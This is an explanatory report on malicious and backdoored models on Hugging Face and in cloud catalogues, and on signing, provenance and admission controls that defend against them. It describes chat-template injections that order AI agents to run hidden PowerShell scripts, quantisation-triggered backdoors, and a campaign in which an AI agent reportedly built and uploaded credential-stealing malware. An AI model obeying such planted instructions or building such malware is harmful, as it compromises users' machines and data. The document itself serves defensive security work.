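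If JFrog's 4% rate applied to the 3,757 flagged models named on GitHub, about 150 would be malicious. This is only an illustration, because JFrog measured a different set of flags and nobody has published a false-alarm rate for Insights DB as a whole. Some of the 150 could also be demonstrations that security researchers refer to deliberately. The count of 419 descendants may also be inflated, because 100 of them come from a single model, YOLO11, and YOLO models are a known source of false alarms.

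Flags can also miss real compromises. Insights DB's backdoor category covers changes to a model's architecture, and Nguyen and colleagues say their study leaves out threats the scanners don't cover, such as poisoned training data. A model like the one Haryati and Zychlinski trained to steal passwords could therefore spread through thousands of repositories without being counted.

### Scan totals since the first surveys

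Earlier measurements of the hub also depend heavily on what each scanner counts. Protect AI reported in *Taking Security at Face Value*, an undated early survey, that it had scanned over 400,000 models and found 3,354 (about 0.8%) that used functions able to run arbitrary code. Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of these as unsafe.

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) counted 13,466 model files in formats that can carry code. Hugging Face's scanner had flagged only 38% of them, mainly because it covered only pickle and formats based on it. The researchers exploited the other 8,329 files themselves, so their result doesn't show how many files attackers had actually used, only how many they could have.

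By 1 April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. That is about 3.7% of the repositories, over four times the rate in its early survey. The increase is not evidence of more attacks, because the company had since extended its scanning to more file formats and kinds of problem.

Nine months later, Nguyen and colleagues collected only 16,977 flagged models from the same company's database. Neither they nor Protect AI explains the difference. The researchers may have counted only "unsafe" models while the company included "suspicious" ones. Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* describes both grades and invites users to dispute a finding, so successful disputes may also have removed some flags. Publishers may have deleted some of the models too. If the researchers did leave out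 suspicious models, the 22.1% applies to the more serious flags, and the total number of flagged models in public code would be higher.

### The missing count for cloud catalogues

None of these studies counts the flagged models in a cloud catalogue or the listings whose original authors have left the hub. Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of GitHub repositories with reusable model names, but they give no total for listings on Vertex AI or Azure.

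The hub's figures are a poor substitute for a catalogue's own. Applying Protect AI's 3.7% to a catalogue of 10,000 models would give about 370 flagged models. Qin and colleagues studied 10,023 popular repositories, of which at most 21 contained unsafe files, and that rate would give about 20. The second figure is probably closer for a catalogue that favours popular models, although it leaves out files that Hugging Face labelled only "caution". Google also blocks models that Hugging Face marks unsafe, so the number its customers can deploy should be lower still.

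Downloads from the hub don't show how many customers are affected either. When Microsoft copies a model to its own storage, the hub may record a single download, even if thousands of customers later deploy the copy. The hub may also record only one download when a company caches a model and many of its developers use the cached copy.

An outside researcher could make a useful start by collecting the names in a public catalogue, looking up each one in Insights DB and checking whether the author's account still exists. Repeating this every week would show how long problem listings stay up. The catalogue's operator would still have to supply the rest:

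- the hub commit behind each stored copy, and the date of copying
- the number of customers who deployed a model after seeing a "suspicious" warning
- the number of live endpoints running a model that the hub has since flagged or removed.

The last number matters most for a recall. One malicious model on 4,000 endpoints is a bigger problem than fifty flagged models that nobody deploys, and only the provider can tell which it has. Google and Microsoft could publish these totals without identifying any customer.

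## Malicious models found in circulation

Most flagged models are probably harmless, but attackers do publish dangerous ones on Hugging Face. Between May and November 2026, researchers reported at least five campaigns there after examining the files and finding malicious code or instructions.

### Five models in 3.27 million repositories

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes the broadest search, in which the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November. It found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total by the next day. The "victims" in the title are downloads, and one person can download a model several times. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

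All five were GGUF files that their publishers advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning a well-known model altered to refuse fewer requests. The original developer rarely offers such a version, so people who want one are used to getting it from strangers.

An account called timdedid published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. If the user's latest message contains "What is", the models' chat template adds a fake system instruction. This instruction tells any AI agent that can use PowerShell, a Windows command line, to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

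Fogel and colleagues had tested this attack in the laboratory, where it worked best on models that follow instructions faithfully. The timdedid model has only 1.7 billion parameters and may often fail to carry out the attack's instruction. Its trigger is so common that any tester would soon type it by accident, but one who only chatted with the model might notice nothing, because the instruction is useless without a command line.

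### A program planted before its trigger

The other account, Mir2k, had 1,946 of the downloads, about 80%. Its two models contained a complete Windows program after the end of the weights. Software that runs GGUF files reads only the parts listed in the file's header, so it ignores the extra bytes and the model works normally. The program, called ollie, gives the attacker remote control of the computer. It can steal saved browser passwords, record keystrokes and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer is idle.

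The attacker relied on the user to start the program. The altered chat template instructs the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell. If the user pastes that line into a terminal, it extracts the program from the model file on the user's disk and runs it.

Mir2k uploaded the models with clean templates on 22 and 24 November. It replaced both templates on 26 November and again about nine hours later, according to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026). The contents of a copy therefore depend on when it was made.

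| Date of the copy | Hidden program | Command in the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| From upload until the first change on 26 November | Present | None |
| Between the two changes on 26 November | Present | Looks for the model file at a fixed location in the Downloads folder |
| After the second change | Present | Searches the user's whole profile and takes the largest GGUF file |

A copy of a Mir2k model from 25 November contains malware that nothing in the file will start, unlike the copies in the earlier ten-day example, which were all either clean or harmful. It would pass a review of its template and answer questions normally. The template is part of the GGUF file, so the attacker's later changes on the hub don't affect existing copies, but they do affect anyone who downloads the latest version, including a company whose cache checks the hub for updates.

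The delay also complicates a recall. Changing the template changes the hash of the whole file, so each model existed in three versions with different hashes. A company that searched its storage only for the final version's hash would miss the other two. The hidden program is easier to remove. Düzgün released a free tool, gguf-radar, that writes a new GGUF file with the same weights but without the extra bytes. Converting the model to safetensors should also remove them, because the safetensors loader rejects any file with leftover bytes.

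Antivirus engines and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). In one model, the attacker put half a megabyte of filler after the program, which hides the program from a scanner that checks only the last few kilobytes. In the other, compression removed the patterns that scanners use to recognise a Windows program.

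Size may also have helped the models go undetected. Cornelißen notes that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, its virus scan covers only files under 2 GB. One of the Mir2k models has 9 billion weights, which would take up 2.25 GB even at 2 bits each.

### Who put the same model on Ollama

One of the timdedid models was also available in the public library of Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer. Cornelißen found that the hash Ollama lists for the model file matched the one Düzgün had published. The model's library page showed 173 downloads on 29 November.

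The Ollama account is also called timdedid, and ThreatRoundup attributes the upload to the same campaign. The attacker most likely uploaded the file to both sites, although anyone could have registered the matching name. None of the reports describes Ollama copying the model from Hugging Face automatically.

The case is therefore poor evidence that ingestion spreads malicious models, but it does show how hard it is to recall one. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 28 November, when they had been downloaded a total of 2,807 times. The Ollama copy was still available the next day, because removing a model from one site doesn't remove identical files from others.

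### A fake that reached the top of the trending list

Catalogues often choose models by popularity, which an attacker can fake. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). A counterfeit named Open-OSS/privacy-filter soon appeared, with a model card copied almost word for word from OpenAI's.

The counterfeit reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) calls these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence is strongest for the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the model had names in one of two patterns typical of automatic generation, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. HiddenLayer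 doesn't estimate how many of the downloads were real.

The copied model card differed from OpenAI's only in its instructions to download the repository and run a file by hand. On Windows, the file fetched a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets.

The repository contained only the first step of the attack, a script that got its next command from a public web page. The attacker could edit that page at any time, so two people with identical copies of the repository could receive different malware. Requesting a fixed commit would not have prevented this. HiddenLayer found almost the same script in six more repositories, which another account had uploaded in April under names such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

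A fake model at the top of the list could become a candidate for both Microsoft's and Google's catalogues. Foundry's search for custom code should have found this one's script, and Hugging Face removed the model soon after HiddenLayer reported it. An attacker who faked the popularity of a model with poisoned weights and no script would probably get further.

### Counterfeits that returned after removal

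The clearest evidence of working infections comes from a campaign that began in September 2026. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts. Most posed as small test versions of the language model Qwen2. The attacker targeted owners of servers with graphics chips who run models through Xinference or GPUStack, two programs for hosting models on a company's own machines.

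The most popular counterfeit, qwen2-tiny, contained no model. If the server's owner had turned on trust_remote_code, the repository's Python code installed a cryptocurrency miner disguised as a Linux system process and removed any rival miners it found. Some versions opened a connection that let the attacker run commands on the server.

By 28 October qwen2-tiny had 28,412 downloads. As in the other cases, the download count doesn't show how many servers were infected, but Pluto Security found evidence that the attack had worked. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency. The researchers also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator had noticed.

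Hugging Face's scanners had raised no warning. They looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, while the attack was in ordinary Python. After complaints about the first wave, Hugging Face removed the linked accounts, and so did ModelScope, a Chinese hub. Within days, 19 more repositories appeared. One later version included a script that could escape from its container and take over the host server. When Antipov wrote on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny, but another account's copy was still available.

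An AI agent can make this kind of return even easier. On 24 November JFrog reported a campaign and concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it. The agent used an attack system called ARTEX and ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an agent that published a fake Llama model, which stole passwords and keys from any machine that loaded it unsafely. The model sent the stolen data to a Hugging Face repository, so a firewall that allowed traffic to the hub might have let the data through. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malware ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's OpenAI key and database password.

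The first model had malicious code in its Python files, two pickle files and its chat template. Recent versions of PyTorch block the pickle files by default, and Transformers runs templates in a restricted environment that blocks the malicious code. Some other servers run templates without that restriction. Only the code in the Python files requires the user to turn on trust_remote_code.

Five hours later, after changing the account's name, the agent published a second fake with no weights or pickle files. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. This version searched for folders and database settings that seem to belong to one model-serving platform, though it is unclear from JFrog's findings which one. Of these campaigns, it comes closest to an attack aimed at a company that hosts models for others.

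Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Only two contained the fake models, while nine were tests of how loading software handles malformed files and two were for stolen data. The two for stolen data were empty when JFrog looked, so there is no known victim apart from the agent.

The attackers in these five campaigns used their own accounts and imitated well-known models, which Google's daily check for missing authors cannot detect. None of the reports on the campaigns describes an attacker taking over an abandoned account name.

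Hugging Face itself was breached in July 2026, but that breach is not one of these campaigns. The company brought in outside forensic specialists and reported no evidence that the attacker had altered public models.

### Five malicious models and 51,700 flagged ones

Malspark's five models amount to about 1.5 per million repositories. Protect AI had reported 51,700 models as unsafe or suspicious by April 2025, which is nearly 37,000 per million, or about 24,000 times Malspark's rate. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many malicious models the hub holds. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) uses Protect AI's figure to support its headline, but Malspark's could be used to support the opposite conclusion.

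Part of the gap comes from what each company counted. Protect AI counted files that could run code, whatever the publisher's intention, and Malspark counted attacks. JFrog made the same distinction in 2024. It found about 100 models that took hidden actions when loaded, but told Ars Technica that only ten were "truly malicious", according to l33tdawg (2024). Most of the rest seemed to be harmless demonstrations.

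Malspark's scan was also narrower than its total suggests. Düzgün describes it as looking for harmful chat templates and for hidden bytes in GGUF files. Only 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, so the rate among those is about 22 per million. The scan would probably have missed a fake Qwen2 model with a miner in its Python files, because such a model has neither a harmful template nor hidden bytes. It would also have missed a model with a backdoor in its weights.

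The count also depends on the date, because a scan covers only what is on the hub that day. Hugging Face had removed the AI agent's 13 repositories two days before the scan. If attackers published 100 malicious models a month and each stayed up for three days, a scan that missed nothing would find about ten on a random day, while users would have had access to 1,200 over a year.

Removal times vary widely. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, by halaali198, describes a fake Qwen2 model, uploaded in March 2026, that gave the attacker remote access to the user's machine. The researcher who found it reported it three days after the upload. The six repositories related to the fake Privacy Filter had been up for about two weeks when HiddenLayer described them.

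Finally, model scans don't cover other misuse of the hub. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that attackers used 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces to promote fake game cheats. At least one installer contained password-stealing malware. These pages may harm far more people than the five GGUF models did, but they are weak evidence of the risk for a cloud catalogue, which doesn't import such pages.

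The reports on the five campaigns, published between May and November 2026, cover 56 repositories: seven from the Privacy Filter campaign, 31 from Pluto Security, 13 from JFrog and five from Malspark. This total is a minimum because it includes only campaigns that researchers noticed and published. It also includes the AI agent's test and storage repositories, so the number of harmful models among the 56 is a little lower.

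### Whether a cloud catalogue delivered any of them

None of these reports names a cloud catalogue that delivered a malicious model to a customer. The nearest documented cases are the second copy on Ollama and the linked accounts on ModelScope, and in both the attacker seems to have used the second site directly. Unit 42 was the only recipient of the malicious models it delivered through Google's and Microsoft's platforms.

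Some of the attacks would not have worked after the models were moved to a cloud. The table shows what would happen if a managed AI platform accepted each model unchanged.

| Campaign | Would it work through a managed platform? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | Probably not | The command searches the customer's own computer, but the model file is on the provider's machine |
| timdedid | Possibly | The customer's agent could receive the order and run it wherever the agent has PowerShell |
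| Fake Privacy Filter | Probably not | Someone has to run the script by hand |
| Fake Qwen2 models | Yes, if the platform allows custom code | The miner would run on the rented machine, probably at the customer's expense |
| AI agent's fake models | Yes, if the platform allows custom code | The code could steal keys available to the container |

The outcome in the last two cases would therefore depend on each company's rules on custom code, and Google's are looser than Microsoft's. Neither company's rules would stop the timdedid attack, which is in the chat template.

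The lack of a confirmed catalogue case is only weak evidence that none has happened. Düzgün, HiddenLayer and Pluto Security started from what was publicly visible on the hub, but a catalogue's stored copies and its customers' endpoints are mostly visible only to the provider. Pluto Security saw nine machines mining but didn't identify their owner, and Antipov doesn't say where that owner got the model.

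Ollama publishes a hash for each file, so Cornelißen could confirm, without downloading the model, that Ollama's library held the malicious file. If Microsoft's catalogue had included the same file and listed it only as "version 1", an outsider could not have identified it this way.

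## Signatures, pinned versions and provenance records

Cornelißen recognised the malicious file on Ollama by its hash. Hashes are also the basis of pinned revisions and digital signatures, the two main ways to check that a model is the one its publisher released.

### Hashes, pins and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short string that software calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, the usual kind for models, produces 64 characters whether the file holds one sentence or 70 gigabytes of weights. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, so files whose hashes match can be treated as identical.

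A matching hash shows that a file's bytes haven't changed since a developer saved the hash, but not "whether they were ever the right bytes" (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing is for the bad days*).

Unit 42 recommends revision pinning, which uses a commit hash to fix a whole repository at one version. The hash also covers the weights, because Git records a hash for each large file. However, the setting that takes the commit hash also accepts a branch name such as "main", which doesn't fix the version because it points to whatever the publisher uploaded last. A model's configuration can also refer to Python code in a different repository, which needs its own pin.

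A publisher creates a digital signature for a model's files with a private key and shares the matching public key so that anyone can check it. Only the private key can produce the signature, so a valid one shows that someone with that key signed these exact bytes. That person could be a criminal, or an honest publisher who unknowingly signed a backdoored model.

### Signing and checking a model, step by step

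The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that covers everything in the model's folder, including weights, configuration and tokenizer. Publishers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a service that lets people sign software without keeping a long-term key.

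With Sigstore, the publisher types one command and logs in. The software then does the rest:

1. It calculates a hash for each file and lists the hashes beside the file names. This list is called a manifest.
2. It creates a temporary pair of keys and sends Sigstore proof of the publisher's login with Google, GitHub or Microsoft.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the temporary key to that login. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
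4. The software signs the manifest and records the signature in a public transparency log, to which anyone can add entries but from which nobody can remove them.
5. It saves the signature, certificate and manifest in a small file, usually called model.sig, which the publisher uploads with the model.

To check the model, a user enters the signer's expected identity, such as an email address, and the company that verified the signer's login. The software confirms that this identity signed the manifest and that the signature is in the log. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the hashes with those in the manifest.

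When users verify a signed model, their choice of which signer's identity to expect matters most. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) says the software has no sensible default for this setting. An attacker can sign a fake Llama model with an ordinary Google account, and the signature will be valid for that account. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of its Granite models to expect the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com, verified by IBM's own login service. Publishing the expected identity on IBM's website is safer than publishing it only on the model's hub page, because someone who took over the hub account could edit that page.

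The log helps publishers more than users. Publishers who monitor it can spot signatures they didn't make, but only after those signatures exist.

Leaving files out of a signature check weakens it. Sigstore's *Releases* describes an option to ignore files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. This is convenient when a user has added notes, but an attacker could add a Python file and the check would still pass. Signing only the weights has a similar effect. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that changes templates and other supporting files after signing. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do so.

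### Who signs models today

Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer released the first stable version of the signing software in April 2025 (Google, 2025). Version 1.1.1 followed in October, still labelled "alpha". Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group behind the standard, said in OpenSSF's July podcast *Signing the Future* (2026) that version 1.2 would come out soon.

NVIDIA is the clearest large adopter of model signing. It has signed the models it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue, since 2025. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. Beyond the software, Google has contributed mainly through Kaggle. According to Maruseac, Kaggle's upload tool creates a signature automatically and Kaggle's servers check it. If someone copies a model from Hugging Face and uploads it to Kaggle this way, the signature would identify the uploader but provide no evidence about the original publisher.

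*How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, a proposal by ralphbean on the project's GitHub page, described how Hugging Face could sign the models it receives. Hugging Face did not do so when the proposal was written. Most models on the hub have no publisher's signature either, so a missing one isn't suspicious. An attacker who replaces a signed model can therefore delete the signature, and only customers who require one will notice.

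Few people check the signatures that exist. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's customers still have to arrange the check themselves. A Kubernetes add-on can check signatures before a model starts, but only for workloads that an administrator has labelled. Maruseac hopes that PyTorch and Ollama will eventually check signatures automatically. Nguyen and colleagues analysed public code and found no signature check in any of the common patterns for loading flagged models.

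### The case for signing, and the objections

Meiklejohn and colleagues argued in 2025 that models have a supply chain problem much like that of software packages. In Nguyen and colleagues' summary of the argument, the remedy is also similar and consists of signatures and signed statements about where each model came from. Several large software registries had already adopted such statements, including Python's in November 2024 and Java's Maven Central in January 2025, according to Sigstore.

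Provenance arguably matters more for models than for software packages. A developer can read a package's source code, but can't tell what a model will do by reading its billions of weights. A customer can establish few things about a model before running it, but one is who produced it.

One objection is that signing and checking models takes time. Most of that time goes to hashing, so it depends on the model's size. At one gigabyte a second, hashing a 70-gigabyte model takes 70 seconds. Downloading it over a one-gigabit connection takes over nine minutes, so the check adds about an eighth to the download time. A platform that starts the same model hundreds of times a day might not want to repeat the check each time. Maruseac suggests checking once after the download and then keeping the files in storage that nobody can change.

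Key management is a more serious problem, because publishers lose private keys and thieves steal them. Hugging Face has long let publishers sign commits with their own keys, but very few do. Sigstore removes the need to keep a key, but publishers then depend on the security of their login and of Sigstore itself. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that let an attacker turn one stolen login token into permanent permission to sign.

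Others may feel, with some evidence, that it is too early to adopt a standard that is still changing. Version 1.0 caused compatibility problems for early adopters of a test format, and version 2 will have a new file format, although Maruseac says version 2 will continue to support the current signatures. A hub that signs automatically, as Kaggle's upload tool does, would spare its users most of this trouble.

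The hardest objection to relying on signatures is that many organisations may change a model before a customer runs it. A signature covers exact bytes, so the original signature no longer matches after the first change. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that some models have dozens of contributors and that checking all of their signatures becomes a bottleneck.

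### Where the publisher's signature stops matching

Suppose DentalAI, a company Unit 42 invented, publishes toothfAIry with its weights in a pickle file and signs the whole folder. A cloud catalogue then copies the model, converts it to safetensors and quantises it.

| Stage | What happens to the files | Does DentalAI's signature still match? |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | DentalAI uploads the signed folder | Yes |
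| Ingestion of the whole folder | The catalogue makes an exact copy | Yes |
| Ingestion without Python files | The catalogue leaves some files out | The standard check fails, but the other files still match their signed hashes |
| Conversion to safetensors | The same numbers go into a new file | Not for the weights |
| Quantisation | New, less precise numbers go into another file | Not for the weights |
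| Deployment | The platform loads the quantised file | Not for the weights, so the customer has only the catalogue's word |

A catalogue can break a publisher's signature when it makes a model safer by removing custom code or pickle files, because this changes what the publisher signed.

Conversion is easier to check than quantisation. It leaves the numbers unchanged, so anyone with DentalAI's signed original can compare the two files' weights block by block. Quantisation changes the numbers, so the checker has to quantise the original again in the same way and see whether the results are identical.

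Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether outsiders can repeat the quantisation of published models. They took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files, which people often use to run quantised models on their own computers, and excluded two that had no weights. None of the remaining 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the process. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148. The main thing missing was a description of the software and computer used for quantising.

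Quantisation involves many small calculations. Some processors multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others round after each step. The difference is tiny, but it can make the software choose a different scale for a block of weights and store different numbers. The same software produced different files on an Apple computer and a Linux one for three of four quantisation types. Changing one compiler setting made all four types match, with no measurable loss of quality in the model tested.

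Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight published files from four repositories. The model cards alone weren't enough to reproduce any of the 4-bit files. When they added the compiler setting and the precision that the publisher had chosen for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly. They never found the settings for the eighth, which came from an older version of the software.

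Even the calibration data, a file of statistics that helps the software decide which weights need the most precision, has to come from the publisher. The researchers recalculated it for one model from the same text the publisher had used and got slightly different statistics, which changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights when used.

Accepting a near match would let an attacker hide small changes to a model. In one test, Liu and Tsai slightly changed the weights for a single word, and the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Their statistical tests couldn't distinguish these changes from the harmless differences between computers. An exact comparison of hashes would have caught the changes.

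### What a catalogue could sign

A catalogue could add its own signature to the quantised file. This would show that the file came from the catalogue, but a dishonest or careless operator could sign a backdoored file just as easily. The customer also needs a signed statement that links the catalogue's version to the original. For toothfAIry, it would include:

- the catalogue's version number and the hash of every file it serves
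- the hub commit it copied, the date, and the identity that signed the original
- the software version, compiler settings and type of processor used to quantise the model
- the precision chosen for each part of the model, and the hash of any calibration data
- the hashes of the chat template and tokenizer.

Liu and Tsai propose a similar statement for the quantising step. Independent organisations would repeat the process and publish their results in a transparency log. Without those results, customers would have to repeat the process themselves or trust the catalogue's statement.

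The current OpenSSF format stores one kind of signed claim per file, so a model with a long history could need dozens of extra files. Version 2 is meant to put all the claims in one file, including claims such as "model B is a quantised version of model A". The designers are still deciding how to stop someone from deleting an inconvenient claim from that file.

The commit and date would be useful even before the rest is ready, because they would supply what Microsoft's "version 1" label leaves out.

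### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model. ralphbean's *OMS model signature and other attestations* distinguishes it from a signature, which shows who approved the files, and from a provenance statement, which describes how they were built.

The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began as inventories of ordinary software. A CycloneDX record can give a model's name, version, supplier, licence and file hashes, the datasets used to develop it and the earlier models it was derived from. SPDX 3.0 has AI fields for details such as training, limitations and energy use, and can link a model to its training data. Both formats can hold most of what a customer would want to know about a model's origin, but most of this information is optional, and neither format requires it to be true.

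*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) measured how much of this information is available for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. An open-source tool generated a CycloneDX record from each model's public page and scored the record's completeness out of 100. The average score was 54, and no model scored above 69.

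Even these scores are generous. Every record gets 20 points for basic fields such as the name of the format, which the tool always fills in. The more informative fields were often empty:

| Information | Share of records that include it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Training or other datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

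The tool may have caused some of the gaps. The fields for intended use and training information were empty in all 97,940 records, although many publishers describe both on their model pages. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method could affect their results.

The larger problem for security is that the scored fields Erfan and colleagues list do not include a model's file hashes or the earlier model it was adapted from, so a record could score 100 without helping a customer identify a tampered copy. Many of the highest-scoring records were for GGUF versions of well-known models, and Liu and Tsai found no file of this kind with a complete account of how its publisher had made it.

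Another weakness is that the tool copies what the repository's owner has written. If an attacker took over DentalAI's name and copied its old model card, the new record could look exactly like the old one. AIBoMGen, a research system that Erfan and colleagues describe, avoids some of this problem by creating and signing the record during training, with hashes of the files involved. A catalogue can't produce such a record afterwards without the publisher's help.

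Good records would make a recall much faster. OpenSSF's GUAC tool combines signed records from many sources. If an investigator marks a dataset as bad, GUAC can list the models that depend on it, and the same approach could find every converted copy of a malicious model. Companies can also use these records to enforce rules. In a test reported in *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026), a cluster blocked a correctly signed model because its bill of materials listed an unacceptable licence.

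### Four attacks on the same model

The table compares these controls in four attacks on toothfAIry customers, assuming that DentalAI signs its releases with a company login and that customers require that signature.

| Attack | Pinned commit | DentalAI's signature | Catalogue's signed statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone takes over DentalAI's old hub name | Stops it, if the pinned version was good | Stops it, unless the attacker can also sign as DentalAI | Shows which commit the catalogue copied |
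| Someone alters a copy | Stops it only if the customer can compare the files' hashes | Stops it for exact copies | Can expose it in a quantised copy, if someone repeats the process |
| Someone steals DentalAI's hub account | Protects customers until they update | Stops it, unless the attacker can also sign as DentalAI | Doesn't stop it |
| DentalAI was malicious from the start | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |

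The attacker who retook the name could copy toothfAIry's old Git history into the new repository, so that requests for the pinned commit worked again. Customers who pinned that commit would still be safe, because its hash can only return the original files. Pinning doesn't help someone who first chooses the model after the takeover and pins the attacker's version. DentalAI's signature would help that customer if the company still controls its email domain. If the domain has lapsed, a new owner might be able to recreate the old address and sign as DentalAI.

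Someone could alter a copy of the model in a catalogue's storage, in a company's cache or on the hub itself. Even an intruder inside Hugging Face could not produce DentalAI's signature for the changed files. Once a catalogue has quantised the model, DentalAI's signature can no longer verify the weights, so the customer depends on someone repeating the quantisation to check them.

A thief who steals DentalAI's Hugging Face password can upload a new version of its model, but cannot sign it as DentalAI without also stealing the company login. Signing does not give this protection if the hub itself signs whatever it receives. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, notes that software uploaded with a stolen token gets the same registry signature as a genuine release.

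A provenance statement can help here by naming the automated process that built the release. A version uploaded from a thief's laptop wouldn't have a statement from DentalAI's usual process. But a thief who controls that process can produce a malicious release with a valid signature and provenance statement, and DentalAI might learn of it only from an unexpected entry in the transparency log.

**A malicious publisher.** If DentalAI planted a backdoor before it signed the model, every check succeeds. The pin keeps customers on the backdoored version, the signature correctly identifies DentalAI, and an honest catalogue operator records where the files came from. Repeating the quantisation reproduces the backdoor exactly.

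DentalAI could even make a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after quantisation. Liu and Tsai cite earlier research on such attacks and say their own method cannot detect them. A catalogue that tests the original but serves the quantised version would also miss the problem, so it needs to look for backdoors in the files customers will run.

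## How organisations decide which third-party models to admit

Signatures and records can help a company identify a model, but the company still has to decide whether to use it. In March 2026, agencies from eight countries, led by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), published updated advice on AI supply chains. They advise organisations to keep a register of the exact model versions they have verified, tested and approved, and to repeat the tests for every new version (*Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the copy of the guide from New Zealand's cyber security agency, NCSC-NZ).

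### From request to retirement

The table sets out a fuller procedure, with the main benefit and cost of each step.

| Step | What it catches or prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| One named employee requests the model and answers for it | Models that nobody needs, or that nobody would notice going wrong | A little management time, and a handover when the owner leaves |
| Staff check the publisher and the licence | Imitation accounts, abandoned names and forbidden uses | Hours per model, or longer if the publisher doesn't reply |
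| The model waits in quarantine, on a machine with no passwords or network access | Harm from code that runs on loading; models that the hub removes during the wait | Delay and a separate machine |
| Scanners examine the files | Known malicious code and some suspicious templates | Minutes of computing, plus staff time for false alarms |
| Specialists test the model's behaviour | Poor accuracy, common triggers and attempts to steal planted passwords | Days of work per version |
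| The company stores an approved copy | Later changes, takeovers and deletions on the hub | Storage, and responsibility for updates |
| Platform rules restrict deployment | Use of unapproved models | Upkeep of the rules, and some blocked work |
| Staff monitor the running model | Odd connections, changes in its answers and new warnings from the hub | Continuing staff time |
| The company recalls or retires the model | Copies that would keep running after a warning | An accurate inventory and a replacement |

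In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories recommend much the same checks. They also tell companies to check that a library's safe-loading settings are on, and warn that a file in an old format can make current software fall back on unsafe code.

Waiting is an easy part of quarantine. Hugging Face disabled the Mir2k models within about six days of the first upload, and the AI agent's fake models on the day they were uploaded. A company that held every new version for 14 days, then checked whether it was still on the hub, would have avoided both. It might still have admitted the six repositories linked to the fake Privacy Filter, which stayed up for about two weeks. The wait has to restart with each version, because Mir2k added its harmful instructions after the first upload. It shouldn't apply to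 security fixes for the software that runs the model, which are often urgent. Waiting also doesn't help against a backdoor that nobody discovers.

Behavioural tests are most useful when run on the model as staff will use it, with the same chat template, quantisation level and tools, including any command line.

Unit 42 recommends keeping an internal copy of any model used in sensitive work, but only after thorough scanning and verification. The company then has to find out for itself when a copy needs replacing. This is a larger burden than storage, which is rarely an obstacle. Twenty 70-gigabyte models, with two earlier versions of each, take up 4.2 terabytes.

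### How the clouds enforce an approved list

A written list does little if staff can ignore it, so the three large clouds let administrators enforce one.

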